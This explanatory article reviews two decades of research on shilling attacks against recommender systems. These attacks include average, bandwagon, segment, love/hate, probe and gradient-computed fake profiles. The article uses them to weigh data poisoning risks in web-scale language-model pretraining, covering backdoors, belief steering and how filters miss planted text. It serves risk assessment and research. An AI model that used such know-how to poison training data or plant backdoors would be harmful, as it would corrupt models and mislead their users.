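# Recommender shilling attacks as evidence for poisoning risks in web-scale pretraining data

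## How recommender systems and language models learn from data that anyone can supply

A recommender system is software that predicts which items a user will like, usually from other users' ratings or behaviour. Online shops, film sites and music services use them to choose what each visitor sees. A shilling attack adds fake user profiles to a recommender system to change what it recommends. The fake users praise or criticise a product, and the software counts their opinions along with everyone else's. Computer scientists have studied these attacks since 2002.

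Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that developers gather from the public web. Anyone can publish there, much as anyone can open an account at an online shop, so a person who plants text on the web may be able to change what a model later writes. Researchers have spent more than twenty years studying how such manipulation works in recommender systems, what it requires and how operators catch it. It is less clear how much of that knowledge applies to language models.

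### Recommendations from a table of ratings

Most shilling research concerns collaborative filtering, which recommends items from patterns in many users' ratings, without using information about the items themselves, such as a film's director or plot. A collaborative filter for films works from a table with a row for each user, a column for each film, and a number wherever a user has rated a film. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, used a table from MovieLens, a film site that their research group ran at the University of Minnesota. The table held 999,799 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, from 7,463 users on 3,404 films, so about 96% of its cells were empty.

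The software predicts the ratings that users haven't supplied. The site can then show a user the predicted rating of a film she looks up, or sort the predictions and show her the top of the list. The second use matters more to a seller. In the MovieLens logs, Lam and Riedl found that the median search for recommendations ended within the first 40 films, so a higher predicted rating for a film in 500th place gains its producer almost nothing.

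The oldest way to fill in a missing rating is the user-based nearest-neighbour method. To predict how a user would rate a film, the program measures the correlation between her ratings of other films and each other person's, then keeps the closest matches who have rated the film in question (Lam and Riedl kept 20). Because some people rate more generously than others, it calculates how far each of these neighbours rated the film above or below their own average. It averages these differences, giving closer matches more weight, and adds the result to the user's own average. If the neighbours rated the film 0.8 points above their averages and hers is 3.5, the prediction is 4.3. The method does not check whether a profile belongs to a real person. To affect her prediction, a shiller's fake profiles must become her neighbours, which they do by rating other films plausibly.

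The item-based method compares columns of the table instead of rows. Two films count as similar if the same people tend to rate them alike, and the prediction for a new film is a weighted average of the user's own ratings of the films most similar to it. Other people's ratings still determine which films count as similar, but the ratings being averaged are the user's own, so a fake profile affects the prediction less directly.

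A third approach, matrix factorisation, compresses the whole table by giving every user and every film a short list of numbers, perhaps fifty each. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts all the numbers until the predictions come as close as possible to the ratings in the table. Some of the numbers may come to track a recognisable trait, such as a liking for old comedies, though nobody labels them. A fake profile shifts a film's numbers in a chosen direction during training, which can change predictions even for users who have little in common with that profile. Of the three methods, this one is closest to the way a language model learns, because both use training data to adjust a shared set of numbers and then make predictions from those numbers.

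Manipulated predictions can also sway the ratings of honest users. Lam and Riedl cite experiments by Cosley and colleagues in which users shifted their ratings towards whatever prediction the system displayed, accurate or not. Those ratings then go into the table the system learns from.

### From web crawl to language model

A language model processes text as tokens, roughly chunks of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. The model picks up facts, opinions and habits of phrasing this way. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, says that modern training uses trillions of tokens and that one of the main sources is Common Crawl, a nonprofit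 archive of billions of web pages. It adds that most developers disclose little about their data, usually only the date when collection ended, the number of tokens and the main types of source.

The clearest view of a large corpus therefore comes from developers who publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolma 3, the corpus that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its open models. The corpus remains a standard reference, listed next to Common Crawl in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field. Dolma 3's web portion began as 104 Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024 and shrank at every processing step.

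| Stage of processing | Web documents remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw collection | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampled into the training mix | 3.15 billion |

The rule-based filters drop pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, are full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, or are not in English. A small classifier then scores each remaining document by how closely it resembles a chosen sample of good text. High-scoring documents can appear in the training mix up to seven times, while low-scoring ones may be left out. About one in eighty crawled documents reaches the final mix, although many of the discarded pages were duplicates of pages that were kept.

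The pipeline is therefore selective, and "unvetted" is too strong a word for its output if it means that nothing was checked. But the filters mostly check the form of a text, not whether its claims are true or who wrote it and why. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that such filters score whole documents and were not designed to find hostile insertions. Human review cannot fill this gap because the finished mix is too large. It contains 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl, and a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 30,000 years to read it.

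Dolma 3 is not unusually large. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026), Ai2 trained even a small model of 2.7 billion parameters on 5.07 trillion tokens in pretraining alone. Developers also reuse one another's data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Korean company SKT that trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Its English web text came mainly from a corpus assembled by the chipmaker Nvidia, and part of its multilingual text came from another public collection, FineWeb2. A planted document that gets into a shared corpus can reach every developer who uses that corpus.

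Pretraining alone yields a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained Olmo 3 first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for good answers, such as solutions that a program could verify. Between pretraining and post-training, they added a "midtraining" stage that used 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully than the pretraining data. Developers have much tighter control over the data in these later stages, but some of it still comes from the public web. Nearly 6% of the midtraining tokens were synthetic questions and answers built from Reddit, and more than a fifth were high-scoring pages from Common Crawl.

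Post-training can weaken a tendency that a model learned from planted text during pretraining. A change that researchers measure right after pretraining may therefore be smaller, or gone, in the assistant that people use.

### Data poisoning and its three aims

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering training data. Shilling is a form of data poisoning because the fake profiles are training data for the recommender. Attackers of language models can have three different aims, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

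One aim of poisoning is to install a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so the backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing. It also has no effect until someone gets the trigger into the model's input.

In belief steering, the poisoner wants the model to favour a claim or product when ordinary people ask ordinary questions, without needing a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this by training small models on planted text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then measuring which rival the models preferred.

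The remaining aim is general degradation, which means making the model worse at everything so that people trust it less or stop using it. Graf and colleagues also count nonsense answers to certain phrases as degradation. But behaviour that depends on a phrase is mechanically a backdoor, whatever the attacker hopes to gain.

Two of these aims, belief steering and general degradation, resemble attacks on recommenders. Lam and Riedl distinguish push attacks, which promote a target item, from nuke attacks, which demote it. Belief steering covers both, since planted text can praise a product or disparage it. Lam and Riedl also describe attacks on a recommender as a whole, perhaps to benefit a competing service. General degradation is the same idea applied to a language model.

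Backdoors fit Lam and Riedl's scheme less well. The closest match is an attack aimed at a subset of users, such as one that promotes a heavy metal album only to people who might plausibly want it. A user's taste then works a little like a trigger. But the attacker cannot activate it at will, and the people who have that taste are the intended audience, whereas a backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that no ordinary user would type.

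A finding that a few documents can install a backdoor is weak evidence that a few documents can change how a model describes a well-known brand. Almost no other text in the corpus contains a rare trigger phrase, but a false claim about a famous car maker is one of many things people have written about that company. A similar contrast exists in recommenders, where Lam and Riedl picked target films with anywhere from no ratings to 2,654 and expected the obscure ones to be easier to manipulate.

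### The origins of shilling research

People faked reviews and ratings for commercial gain before researchers studied the practice. Lam and Riedl note that Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 to promoting new films with quotes from invented critics, and that some eBay users were buying good ratings from other members. Chrysanthos Dellarocas analysed unfair ratings in online marketplaces' reputation systems in 2000.

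Research on attacks against collaborative filtering itself began two years later in Ireland, when O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) presented an attack in *Promoting Recommendations*. In September of that year, O'Mahony and colleagues published *Towards Robust Collaborative Filtering*. They criticized researchers for comparing many algorithms without considering robustness, the ability to make good predictions when some of the data are wrong, and argued that robustness should be judged with malicious users in mind. Their experiments covered the user-based method. In 2004, Lam and Riedl added the item-based method, measured the effect on recommendation lists as well as predicted ratings, and asked whether an operator would notice an attack.

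Two decades of papers on attack and defence followed. In early work, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005) reported in *Recommender Systems* that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the ratings. Other researchers looked for algorithms that are harder to manipulate. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, for example, uses theory and experiments to show that nearest-neighbour methods can be highly susceptible, while two other classes of algorithm are relatively robust. A later review, *Shilling attacks against collaborative recommender systems*, traces the vulnerability to the openness of these systems, which also makes them useful.

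### The inference from recommenders to language models

Recommender systems and language models both accept unvetted input, small inputs can have large effects in both, and fakes are cheap to produce. These facts alone do not show that steering a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its day, is cheap.

The argument is easier to test as arithmetic. Suppose an attacker needs *n* planted documents in the final training corpus, and each attempt to plant one costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the inclusion probability. The attacker then needs about *n*/*p* attempts, at an expected total cost of roughly *n* × *c* / *p*. The premise about unvetted input means that *p* is not tiny, the premise about large effects means that *n* is small, and the premise about cheap fakes means that *c* is low. If the estimate of any one of these is off by a factor of a thousand, the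 estimated total cost is off by the same factor.

To measure *p*, someone would have to follow planted text through the website's moderation, crawling, text extraction and filtering, and count what is left. The equivalent figure for a recommender is the share of fake profiles that a working platform, with its defences running, still uses to compute recommendations. Experiments that insert fake profiles directly into a stored table of ratings assume that this share is 100%. Measuring *p* for frontier models is harder still because outsiders cannot inspect the filters.

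Measuring *n* requires a curve relating the amount of planted material to the change in behaviour. Recommender researchers can plot attack size, the number of fake profiles, against prediction shift, the average change in the target's predicted rating, or against hit ratio, the share of users whose top-N list contains the target. The equivalent for a language model is the change in how often it favours the planted claim, measured after post-training and at frontier scale. It also matters whether the effect depends on the number of planted documents or on the poison rate, their share of all training tokens. In a corpus the size of Dolma 3, a poison rate of 0.001% means about 59 million tokens. Graf and colleagues use a threshold of 250 documents for backdoors, taken from earlier work by Souly and colleagues. At average length, those documents would come to fewer than 400,000 tokens.

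The market prices of fake accounts and reviews cover only part of the cost *c*, although they make it look like the easiest of the three to find. Lam and Riedl include in an attacker's costs the work of learning enough about the target system and of getting past obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated sign-ups. Deleted accounts and removed posts also cost money, but the formula already counts them through *p*, so including them in *c* would count them twice.

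A practical poisoning attack needs planted text that is cheap to post, likely to survive moderation and filtering, and effective once it is in the corpus. Even good measurements of these three properties would not show that an attack is practical if they came from different attacks, because the properties may conflict. Repetitive text costs little to produce in bulk, but moderators and duplicate filters are best at removing it. Varied, careful writing may survive more often but cost more per document.

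## How fake profiles change a recommendation

The number of fake profiles an attacker needs depends on what each one contains. A profile containing only a 5 rating for the target film would barely affect a nearest-neighbour system, because it would not become anyone's neighbour. Most of the ratings in a fake profile are therefore for films the attacker doesn't care about.

Researchers divide a fake profile into four parts. The target item gets the highest possible rating in a push attack and the lowest in a nuke attack. Selected items are a few that the attacker chooses for a reason, such as their popularity with the users the attack is meant to reach. Some attacks have no selected items. Filler items, usually chosen at random, serve only to make the profile resemble a real user's. The attacker leaves all other items unrated, as real users do with most of a catalogue.

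The best-known hand-designed attacks differ mainly in how they rate the selected and filler items. The table describes seven of them for a film site with a 1-to-5 rating scale. All are push attacks except love/hate, which demotes its target.

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the site's overall average | The overall average |
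| Average | None | Ratings around each film's own average | The average rating of every filler film |
| Bandwagon | Famous hits, rated 5 | Random ratings around the overall average | Which films are hits |
| Segment | Films that a particular audience loves, rated 5 | All rated 1 | What that audience loves |
| Love/hate | None | All rated 5 | Nothing |
| Popular | Widely rated films, rated 2 if people like them more and 1 if less | None | Which films are popular, which of those people prefer, and how the system makes predictions |
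| Probe | Films and ratings taken from the system's own recommendations | None | A few popular films to start from |

*Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes the knowledge cost, which is the effort of filling in the last column, from the execution cost, which is the effort of creating the accounts and entering the ratings. Software can do much of the execution, but they argue that it still matters because a site can limit how fast anyone builds up a profile. An attack that works with a few short profiles is therefore more practical than one that needs many long ones.

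### From fake neighbour to false prediction

As a formula, the user-based method's prediction is:

*p*(*u*, *i*) = *m*(*u*) + Σ *w*(*u*, *v*) × [*r*(*v*, *i*) − *m*(*v*)] / Σ |*w*(*u*, *v*)|

Here *p*(*u*, *i*) is the predicted rating of film *i* for user *u*, *m* is a person's average rating, and both sums run over the neighbours *v*. The weight *w*(*u*, *v*) is larger for closer matches, and *r*(*v*, *i*) − *m*(*v*) is how far the neighbour's rating of the film is above or below their average.

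Suppose a user's average rating is 3.6 and she has 20 neighbours with equal weights. Each neighbour gave the target film their own average rating, so every deviation is zero and the prediction is 3.6. Ten fake profiles then replace ten of these neighbours. The fakes also average 3.6, but they rated the target 5, a deviation of 1.4. The average deviation becomes (10 × 1.4 + 10 × 0) / 20 = 0.7, and the prediction rises to 4.3.

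In this example, each fake profile in the neighbourhood adds 0.07 points to the prediction, which reaches 5 only when fakes fill all 20 places. A fake's effect depends on the gap between its rating of the target and its own average rating. A fake that gave every other film low marks would therefore add more than 0.07, provided it still resembled the user closely enough to be a neighbour.

Getting into the neighbourhood is the harder part. Lam and Riedl used a version of the method that ignores anyone whose correlation with the user is below 0.1. It also reduces the weight of people who have rated fewer than 50 films in common with the user. For example, someone with 20 films in common gets 20/50 of the weight their correlation would otherwise give them. An earlier attack worked poorly against this version because its fakes had rated too few films. Lam and Riedl solved this crudely by making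 each fake rate every film on the site, so that it shared with each real user every film that user had rated.

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives a small example of fake profiles displacing a real neighbour. Alice uses a book site with seven other genuine users and ratings between 0 and 1. The user most like her, with a correlation of 0.97, rated the target book 0, so the site would predict that she will hate it. An attacker then adds five fake profiles. One copies Alice's ratings and another copies those of her closest match, but both rate the target book 1. If the site uses Alice's three nearest neighbours, two are now fake, and it recommends the book.

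Outsiders rarely have the knowledge needed to copy real profiles. The attacks in the table need less, and most of them use profiles designed to resemble many users moderately well rather than a few users perfectly.

### Resembling the average user

Fake profiles in the random attack correlate with a real user only by chance. Their ratings have a realistic spread, but they are as likely to rate a bad film highly as a good one. The average user in Lam and Riedl's data had rated 134 films. With that many films in common, a profile of purely random ratings would exceed the 0.1 correlation cut-off about one time in eight.

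The average attack works better because people's tastes overlap. Most users rate a well-liked film above their own average and a poor film below it. A fake profile whose ratings follow each film's average shares this pattern, so it correlates at least weakly with a great many users. These averages are often easy to get. Lam and Riedl point out that MovieLens displayed them to users and that the Internet Movie Database published similar figures. The attacker may not need many of them. Mobasher and colleagues report that the attack can work just as well against the user-based method when the fake profiles rate only a small subset of films.

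In a bandwagon attack, the shiller creates fake profiles that give top marks to a few hits. Those hits attract a large share of all ratings, so each fake profile has items in common with most users and agrees with many of them. The lecture slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* use the Harry Potter series as their example. The shiller doesn't need to know average ratings, because anyone can find out which films or books are hits without studying the site.

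In tests on MovieLens 100K, a public set of 100,000 ratings by 943 users on 1,682 films, the bandwagon attack shifted the user-based method's predictions almost as far as the average attack did, and it got the target into more users' top-N lists. Hiding the average ratings would therefore be a weak defence for a site that uses this method. O'Mahony and colleagues likewise found that attackers can succeed with little knowledge of the ratings.

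### Lam and Riedl's experiment

The fullest early measurements come from Lam and Riedl, who added 25, 50 or 100 fake profiles to a MovieLens table of about a million ratings. They ran 24 experiments, one for each combination of attack size, recommendation method (user-based or item-based), attack type (random or average) and aim (push or nuke). Every fake profile rated all 22 target films 5 in a push attack or 1 in a nuke attack.

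The table shows how many points the push attacks added to the targets' predicted ratings on the 5-point scale. The second and third columns are calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Fakes | Fakes as a share of genuine users | Fake ratings as a share of genuine ratings | Random, user-based | Average, user-based | Random, item-based | Average, item-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3% | 8.5% | 0.50 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
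| 50 | 0.7% | 17.0% | 0.67 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 34.0% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

A shift of one point is large, because the target films averaged only about 3.1 before the attack and could rise by less than two points. Nuke attacks on the user-based method had a somewhat smaller effect, with 100 fake profiles from the average attack lowering predictions by 0.96 points. Every push attack shifted the item-based method's predictions far less. The random nuke attack on that method slightly raised the targets' predictions instead of lowering them. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, though in small examples they had seen an attack push an item for some users while nuking it for others.

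The effect on recommendation lists was larger. Before the attack, the user-based method put an average of 0.57 target films in each user's top 40. That rose to about 8 with 25 average fakes and to about 11.5, more than a quarter of the list, with 100. The item-based method started at 0.24 and stayed below one film per list in every push attack.

The two kinds of measurement did not always agree, because a film's predicted rating can rise without passing those of its competitors. When Lam and Riedl increased the average attack on the item-based method from 25 fake profiles to 100, the prediction shift grew from 0.36 to 0.47, but the targets appeared in fewer top-40 lists.

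The attacks hardly changed overall accuracy, and none raised the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, by more than 0.023 points. An operator who watched only this number could easily miss an attack that had taken over a quarter of every list. Still, Lam and Riedl did not dismiss accuracy measures as a way to spot attacks, because researchers often treat differences of this size between two algorithms as significant. They also noted that an operator could have caught these fakes at once by looking for users with an unreasonable number of ratings.

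In the attack by 100 average fakes on the user-based method, films with few ratings gained the most appearances in top-40 lists. The number of ratings a film already had explained 87% of the variation in this gain (*r*² = 0.874), but it made little difference under the item-based method. A film's average rating was related to how far its predicted ratings moved under both methods, but not to its gain in list appearances. Lam and Riedl had also expected disagreement among users about a film to matter, but it predicted neither the change in predicted ratings nor the gain in list appearances.

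These correlations rest on only 22 films, but the one for popularity suggests that new films are more vulnerable to shilling because they have few ratings. They are also the films that producers most want to promote. One long-standing MovieLens member was convinced that people were already shilling new releases there, but Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of it and found none.

### A small share of users, a large share of ratings

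The 25 fake profiles made up only 0.3% of users but supplied 85,100 ratings, equal to 8.5% of the genuine total, and 100 fakes supplied the equivalent of more than a third of it. Each fake rated all 3,404 films, about 25 times as many as the average genuine user, who had rated 134. The experiment shows that a few accounts can do a lot of damage if the site lets each of them enter thousands of ratings, but not that a tiny share of the data is enough.

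Fake profiles often made up an even larger share of the raters for a single target film. Half of the 22 films had fewer than 100 genuine ratings, so 25 fakes made up at least a fifth of the raters for each of those films.

In later experiments, by contrast, the number of fake profiles can overstate an attack's share of the data. On MovieLens 100K, a typical average attack used filler items equal to 3% of the catalogue, or about 50 films per fake profile, while the average genuine user had rated 106. A 10% attack on that dataset adds 94 fake profiles but only about 4,800 ratings, or 4.8% of the genuine total. By number of users, it is some 30 times as large as Lam and Riedl's smallest attack, but it supplies a smaller share of the data.

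Applying a percentage from this literature to language models requires specifying what it is a percentage of, because planted text can be a tiny share of a corpus's tokens but most of its text about an obscure product.

### Why extra fakes added little

The first 25 average fakes moved the user-based method's predictions by 1.03 points. The next 25 added 0.16, and the 50 after that added 0.11. Per fake, the last batch had about a twentieth of the effect of the first.

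The size of the neighbourhood offers one explanation, though this is an inference from the settings Lam and Riedl report and not a conclusion they draw. The program consulted at most 20 neighbours for each prediction. Because every fake had rated every film, all 25 fakes in the smallest attack could compete for those places, enough to fill the whole neighbourhood of any user they resembled closely. A larger attack can only give the program more fakes to choose from, so that the best 20 match the user a little better and displace some of the remaining real neighbours.

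The random attack levelled off more slowly than the average attack, as expected from this explanation. Going from 25 fakes to 100 increased the effect of the random attack by 66% and that of the average attack by 26%. Few random fakes resemble any given user, so 25 of them would usually leave places open for more.

A reviewer had suggested that the user-based method was easy to attack because it used only 20 neighbours. Lam and Riedl repeated some of the experiments with 500 and found very small differences, with the larger neighbourhood slightly easier to shill overall. If competition for the 20 places fully explained the fakes' influence, 25 fakes among 500 neighbours should have had much less of it.

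Part of the answer may be that 18 of the 22 target films had fewer than 500 genuine raters to draw on, and six had fewer than 20. On those six, fake profiles could take places without displacing genuine raters. On a film with 17 genuine ratings, 25 fakes make up 60% of the raters, 50 make up 75% and 100 make up 85%, so each additional fake changes the average less, even when the number of places is unlimited.

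The rating scale also limits how much additional fakes can do, because they can't raise a prediction that is already at the maximum of 5. About 29% of the predictions for target films had reached 5 with 25 average fakes, and 48% had with 100. The levelling off probably has all of these causes, but how much each contributed can't be determined from Lam and Riedl's results.

A curve that flattens at 25 fakes because of a limit of 20 neighbours gives no reason to expect a similar plateau in the effect of planted text on language models, which have no fixed number of neighbours to fill.

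### A different attack for the item-based method

Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer the item-based method, partly because it had resisted their attacks so well. The method's formula is:

*p*(*u*, *i*) = Σ *s*(*i*, *j*) × *r*(*u*, *j*) / Σ *s*(*i*, *j*)

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between the target film *i* and another film *j* that the user has rated, and the sums run over the most similar films. A shiller can affect only the similarities. He can choose every rating in a fake user's row of the table, but he can only add ratings to a film's column, which still contains all the genuine ones.

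The usual similarity measure takes each person who rated both films, multiplies that person's two deviations from their own average, adds up the products, and scales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. An average fake contributes little to this sum. It rates the target about 1.4 above its own average, but it rates a film that averages 4.0 only about 0.4 above, so the product is about 0.6. For a film that averages 3.2, the product is about −0.6. Average fakes therefore make the target slightly more similar to well-liked films in general, but not strongly similar to any of them.

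Burke and colleagues found the fake profiles that had deceived the user-based method made the target book less similar to Alice's favourite, but a different pattern of ratings succeeded. When the attacker gave the target and Alice's favourites the same high ratings and varied the ratings of the books she disliked, the similarity between the target and her favourite rose from −0.78 to 0.77.

That attack requires the attacker to know one person's tastes and to write new fakes for every victim. Mobasher and colleagues made it practical by aiming at a group. In their segment attack, each fake gives 5 to the target and a few films the group loves, and 1 to everything else. Almost all of a fake's ratings are 1, so its mean rating is barely above 1, and the target and the chosen films are each nearly 4 points above that mean. The product of the target's deviation and a chosen film's deviation is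 close to 16, compared with 0.6 for the average fake. The films rated 1 have deviations near zero, so the target does not become similar to them.

Mobasher and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens 100K with five horror films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. The target audience was users who had given at least three of them a 4 or 5. Averaged over 50 target films, the attack had some effect on users in general and a much stronger effect on the horror fans. A second test with Harrison Ford's films showed the same pattern. The attack also worked strongly on a looser group of users who liked only two of the five horror films, so an attacker doesn't need to define the audience very precisely.

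Published figures disagree about how far the segment attack outperforms the average attack. By one account, a 1% segment attack, about nine fake profiles, put the target film in the top ten for roughly 30% of horror fans, while an average attack needed 10% to reach the same share of all users. But Mobasher and colleagues' own chart shows the 10% average attack with a hit ratio below 3%, even for lists of 50 films. If the chart is right, the segment attack's advantage is much greater than tenfold. The comparison also favours the segment attack because it counts only horror fans for that attack but all users for the average attack, though a seller might not mind that difference.

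The nine fake profiles may also be a larger attack than they sound. In the general form of the segment profile, every remaining film gets a 1, so nine such profiles would add about 15,000 ratings, or 15% of the genuine total.

The item-based method therefore seemed resistant largely because researchers had tested it against the random and average attacks, which suited a different method. Within about a year, a new attack design was more effective against it.

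### Attacks that exploit the formula

In the user-based formula, a fake profile's influence depends on how far its rating of the target lies from its own average. The love/hate attack exploits this without any knowledge of the site. A fake that gives 50 random films a 5 and the target a 1 has an average of about 4.9, so the target's deviation is −3.9. A fake from the average attack that gives the target a 1 has a deviation of only about −2.6.

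On MovieLens 100K, the love/hate attack was the most effective of the nuke attacks (those meant to lower a film's predicted rating) tested on the user-based method. It shifted predictions almost twice as much as the average attack. When reversed to promote a film, it did worse than even the random attack. One reason for the difference is that, on a 1-to-5 scale, a typical prediction of 3.6 can fall by 2.6 points but rise by only 1.4.

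The love/hate attack failed completely against the item-based method. That method predicts a low rating only if the target resembles films the user dislikes, and a fake profile that gives everything else high ratings doesn't create that resemblance. A reversed bandwagon attack, which gives low ratings to both the target and well-known flops, worked nearly as well against this method as the average attack did.

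The popular attack uses the same arithmetic to promote a film. Its fakes rate widely seen films 2 if people tend to like them and 1 if they don't. These ratings are very low, but they put the films in the right order. Correlation depends on the order and spacing of ratings, not their level, so the fakes still resemble many real users. Each fake's average rating is about 1.5, so a 5 for the target is about 3.5 above that average. In the earlier example with 20 equal neighbours, eight such fakes would raise the prediction from 3.6 to 5, while the average attack would need 20.

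In a probe attack, the attacker rates a few popular films, asks the system for recommendations, and adds the recommended films and their predicted ratings to the fake profile. Because those predictions are based on real neighbours' opinions, the profile comes to resemble theirs.

An attack's design strongly affects how well it works against the user-based method. In a direct comparison at an attack size of 2%, the popular attack put the target into the top-ten lists of 65% of users, and the probe attack put it into those of 34%. The average attack reached only 3%, although its fake profiles also rated the 100 most frequently rated films. Attackers can often get the ratings they need from the site itself, or use best-seller lists and counts of good and bad reviews instead.

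The dataset behind these three figures is uncertain. Each fake rated about 100 films, and the stated filler size is 1.7% of the catalogue, which implies a catalogue of around 5,900 films. In MovieLens 100K, the usual dataset for this line of work, 100 films would be 5.9%. Either the experiment used a larger dataset or the percentage is wrong, so "2%" can't safely be converted into a number of fakes. This does not affect the ranking, because all three attacks were the same size. With the same number of fakes, a better choice of ratings raised the hit ratio about twentyfold, and researchers later went further by having a computer calculate the ratings.

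## Fake profiles computed to fool a trained model

A person can work out by hand which fake ratings will move a nearest-neighbour prediction. This is much harder for matrix factorisation and neural networks, where fake ratings affect predictions through training. Researchers therefore wrote programs that adjust the fake ratings until a model trained on them recommends the target. Poisoning any neural network poses the same mathematical problem, so this part of shilling research is the closest to the poisoning of language models.

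### Choosing data for a model that will learn from it

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, write the problem as one optimisation nested inside another. Call the genuine data *G*, the fake data *F* and the model's numbers *θ*. The operator, who can't tell the two kinds of data apart, trains the model on both:

*θ*(*F*) = the *θ* that minimises *L*(*G*, *θ*) + *L*(*F*, *θ*)

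Here *L* is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. The attacker's loss *A* is small when the trained model scores the target above other items for genuine users. The attacker tries to choose the *F* that minimises *A*(*θ*(*F*)), but controls only *F* and has to predict how it will affect the trained model.

Trying every possibility is hopeless. If the system records only whether a user has visited a place, 131 fake users and 14,000 places allow 2 to the power of 1.8 million combinations, and testing each one means training a model. A gradient narrows the search by showing how much *A* would change if a single fake entry changed slightly. It has two parts:

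d*A*/d*F* = ∂*A*/∂*F* + ∂*A*/∂*θ* × d*θ*/d*F*

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of the fake data on predictions for genuine users. In ordinary matrix factorisation it is zero, because those predictions use only the numbers for the user and the item. The rest of the gradient comes from the fake data's effect on training, and its d*θ*/d*F* factor takes the most computation. Calculating it exactly means storing the model after each training step and then working backwards through every step, so memory and time both grow in proportion to the number of steps.

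### Shortcuts through the calculation

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) derives how one fake rating changes an item's numbers in a matrix factorisation model, without retracing the model's training. The derivation relies on the fact that no small change to the finished model's numbers can improve the fit, and it assumes that the genuine users' numbers stay fixed. In the resulting formula, a high fake rating pulls the item's numbers roughly towards the fake user's own, and the pull weakens as the item gathers more ratings. Filler items determine the fake user's numbers, and so which genuine users the target item moves towards.

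Tests of the method used 20 million MovieLens ratings and assumed an attacker who knew every rating, the algorithm and its settings. The computed profiles moved the target's ratings further than uniformly random profiles did, but random profiles are a weak baseline. In one version, the fake users rated films picked at random, and a simple statistical test could distinguish their choices from those of genuine users. A second version, which also rewarded resemblance to ordinary rating behaviour, passed the test but was slightly less effective.

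In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) used a different shortcut, an influence function, which estimates without retraining the model how a prediction would change if one training example were removed. They used it to find the 400 genuine users who most affected predictions for the target item, then calculated which filler items would get the target into those users' top-ten lists.

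On a Yelp dataset of 504,713 ratings by 11,534 users, 58 fake profiles with 21 ratings each raised the hit ratio from 0.15% to 22.6%, compared with 17.6% for the better of two attacks by Li and colleagues. With 577 fake profiles, the gap was proportionally much smaller, at 68.1% against 64.4%, so better calculation helped most when the attacker had few accounts. The influence function contributed little on this dataset, since a version that optimised for all genuine users reached 23.0%.

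The program calculated which 20 filler items to use, but drew their ratings at random around each item's average, as in an average attack. Fang and colleagues did not run an ordinary average attack for comparison, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the calculated choice of fillers contributed.

### Two faults in the early tests

Tang and colleagues found two faults in four earlier papers, including both of these. First, the attacks left out all or most of the part of the gradient that runs through training, even though all the model's parameters change when the operator trains on the fake data. This made the attacks weaker than they could have been. Second, the researchers tested the attacks on the same kind of model they had used to compute the fake profiles, which made the attacks look stronger than they were. Fang and colleagues did hide some ratings and one of the model's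 settings from the attacker, but the attacker still knew that the system used matrix factorisation.

To measure the effect of the missing gradient, Tang and colleagues built a toy dataset with 900 genuine users, 100 fakes and 300 items. Working back through all 100 training steps gave a hit ratio of 56.8%, compared with 36.8% for a version that went back only about five steps. But the full calculation did not give the strongest attack when they computed the fakes on an autoencoder, a type of neural network.

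One experiment tested the attack on unfamiliar models using Gowalla, a record of visits by about 13,100 users to 14,000 venues. The 131 fake profiles were computed on a surrogate, the attacker's own stand-in for the real model, and six kinds of recommender were then trained from scratch on the poisoned data. The hit ratio was the share of users whose top 50 recommendations included at least one of five target venues, which came from the most visited 5%. Fakes computed on a matrix factorisation surrogate raised this ratio from 15.0% to 25.5% for an item-based method, but only from 11.8% to 12.5% for one neural network. The attack had some effect on every model, but an attacker could not have predicted how large the effect would be.

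Tang and colleagues also report that the attack works less well on unpopular targets, which is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. When the attacked model was the same type as the surrogate, the hit ratio rose by 3.9 points for the most visited venues and 1.8 points for the least visited half. The increase for the popular venues was about 40%, while the ratio for the least visited half rose nearly 37-fold, from 0.05% to 1.83%. Lam and Riedl had found that obscure films gained the most list appearances under the user-based method, so the advantage of an obscure target depends on the model and the measure.

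### Profiles written by a neural network

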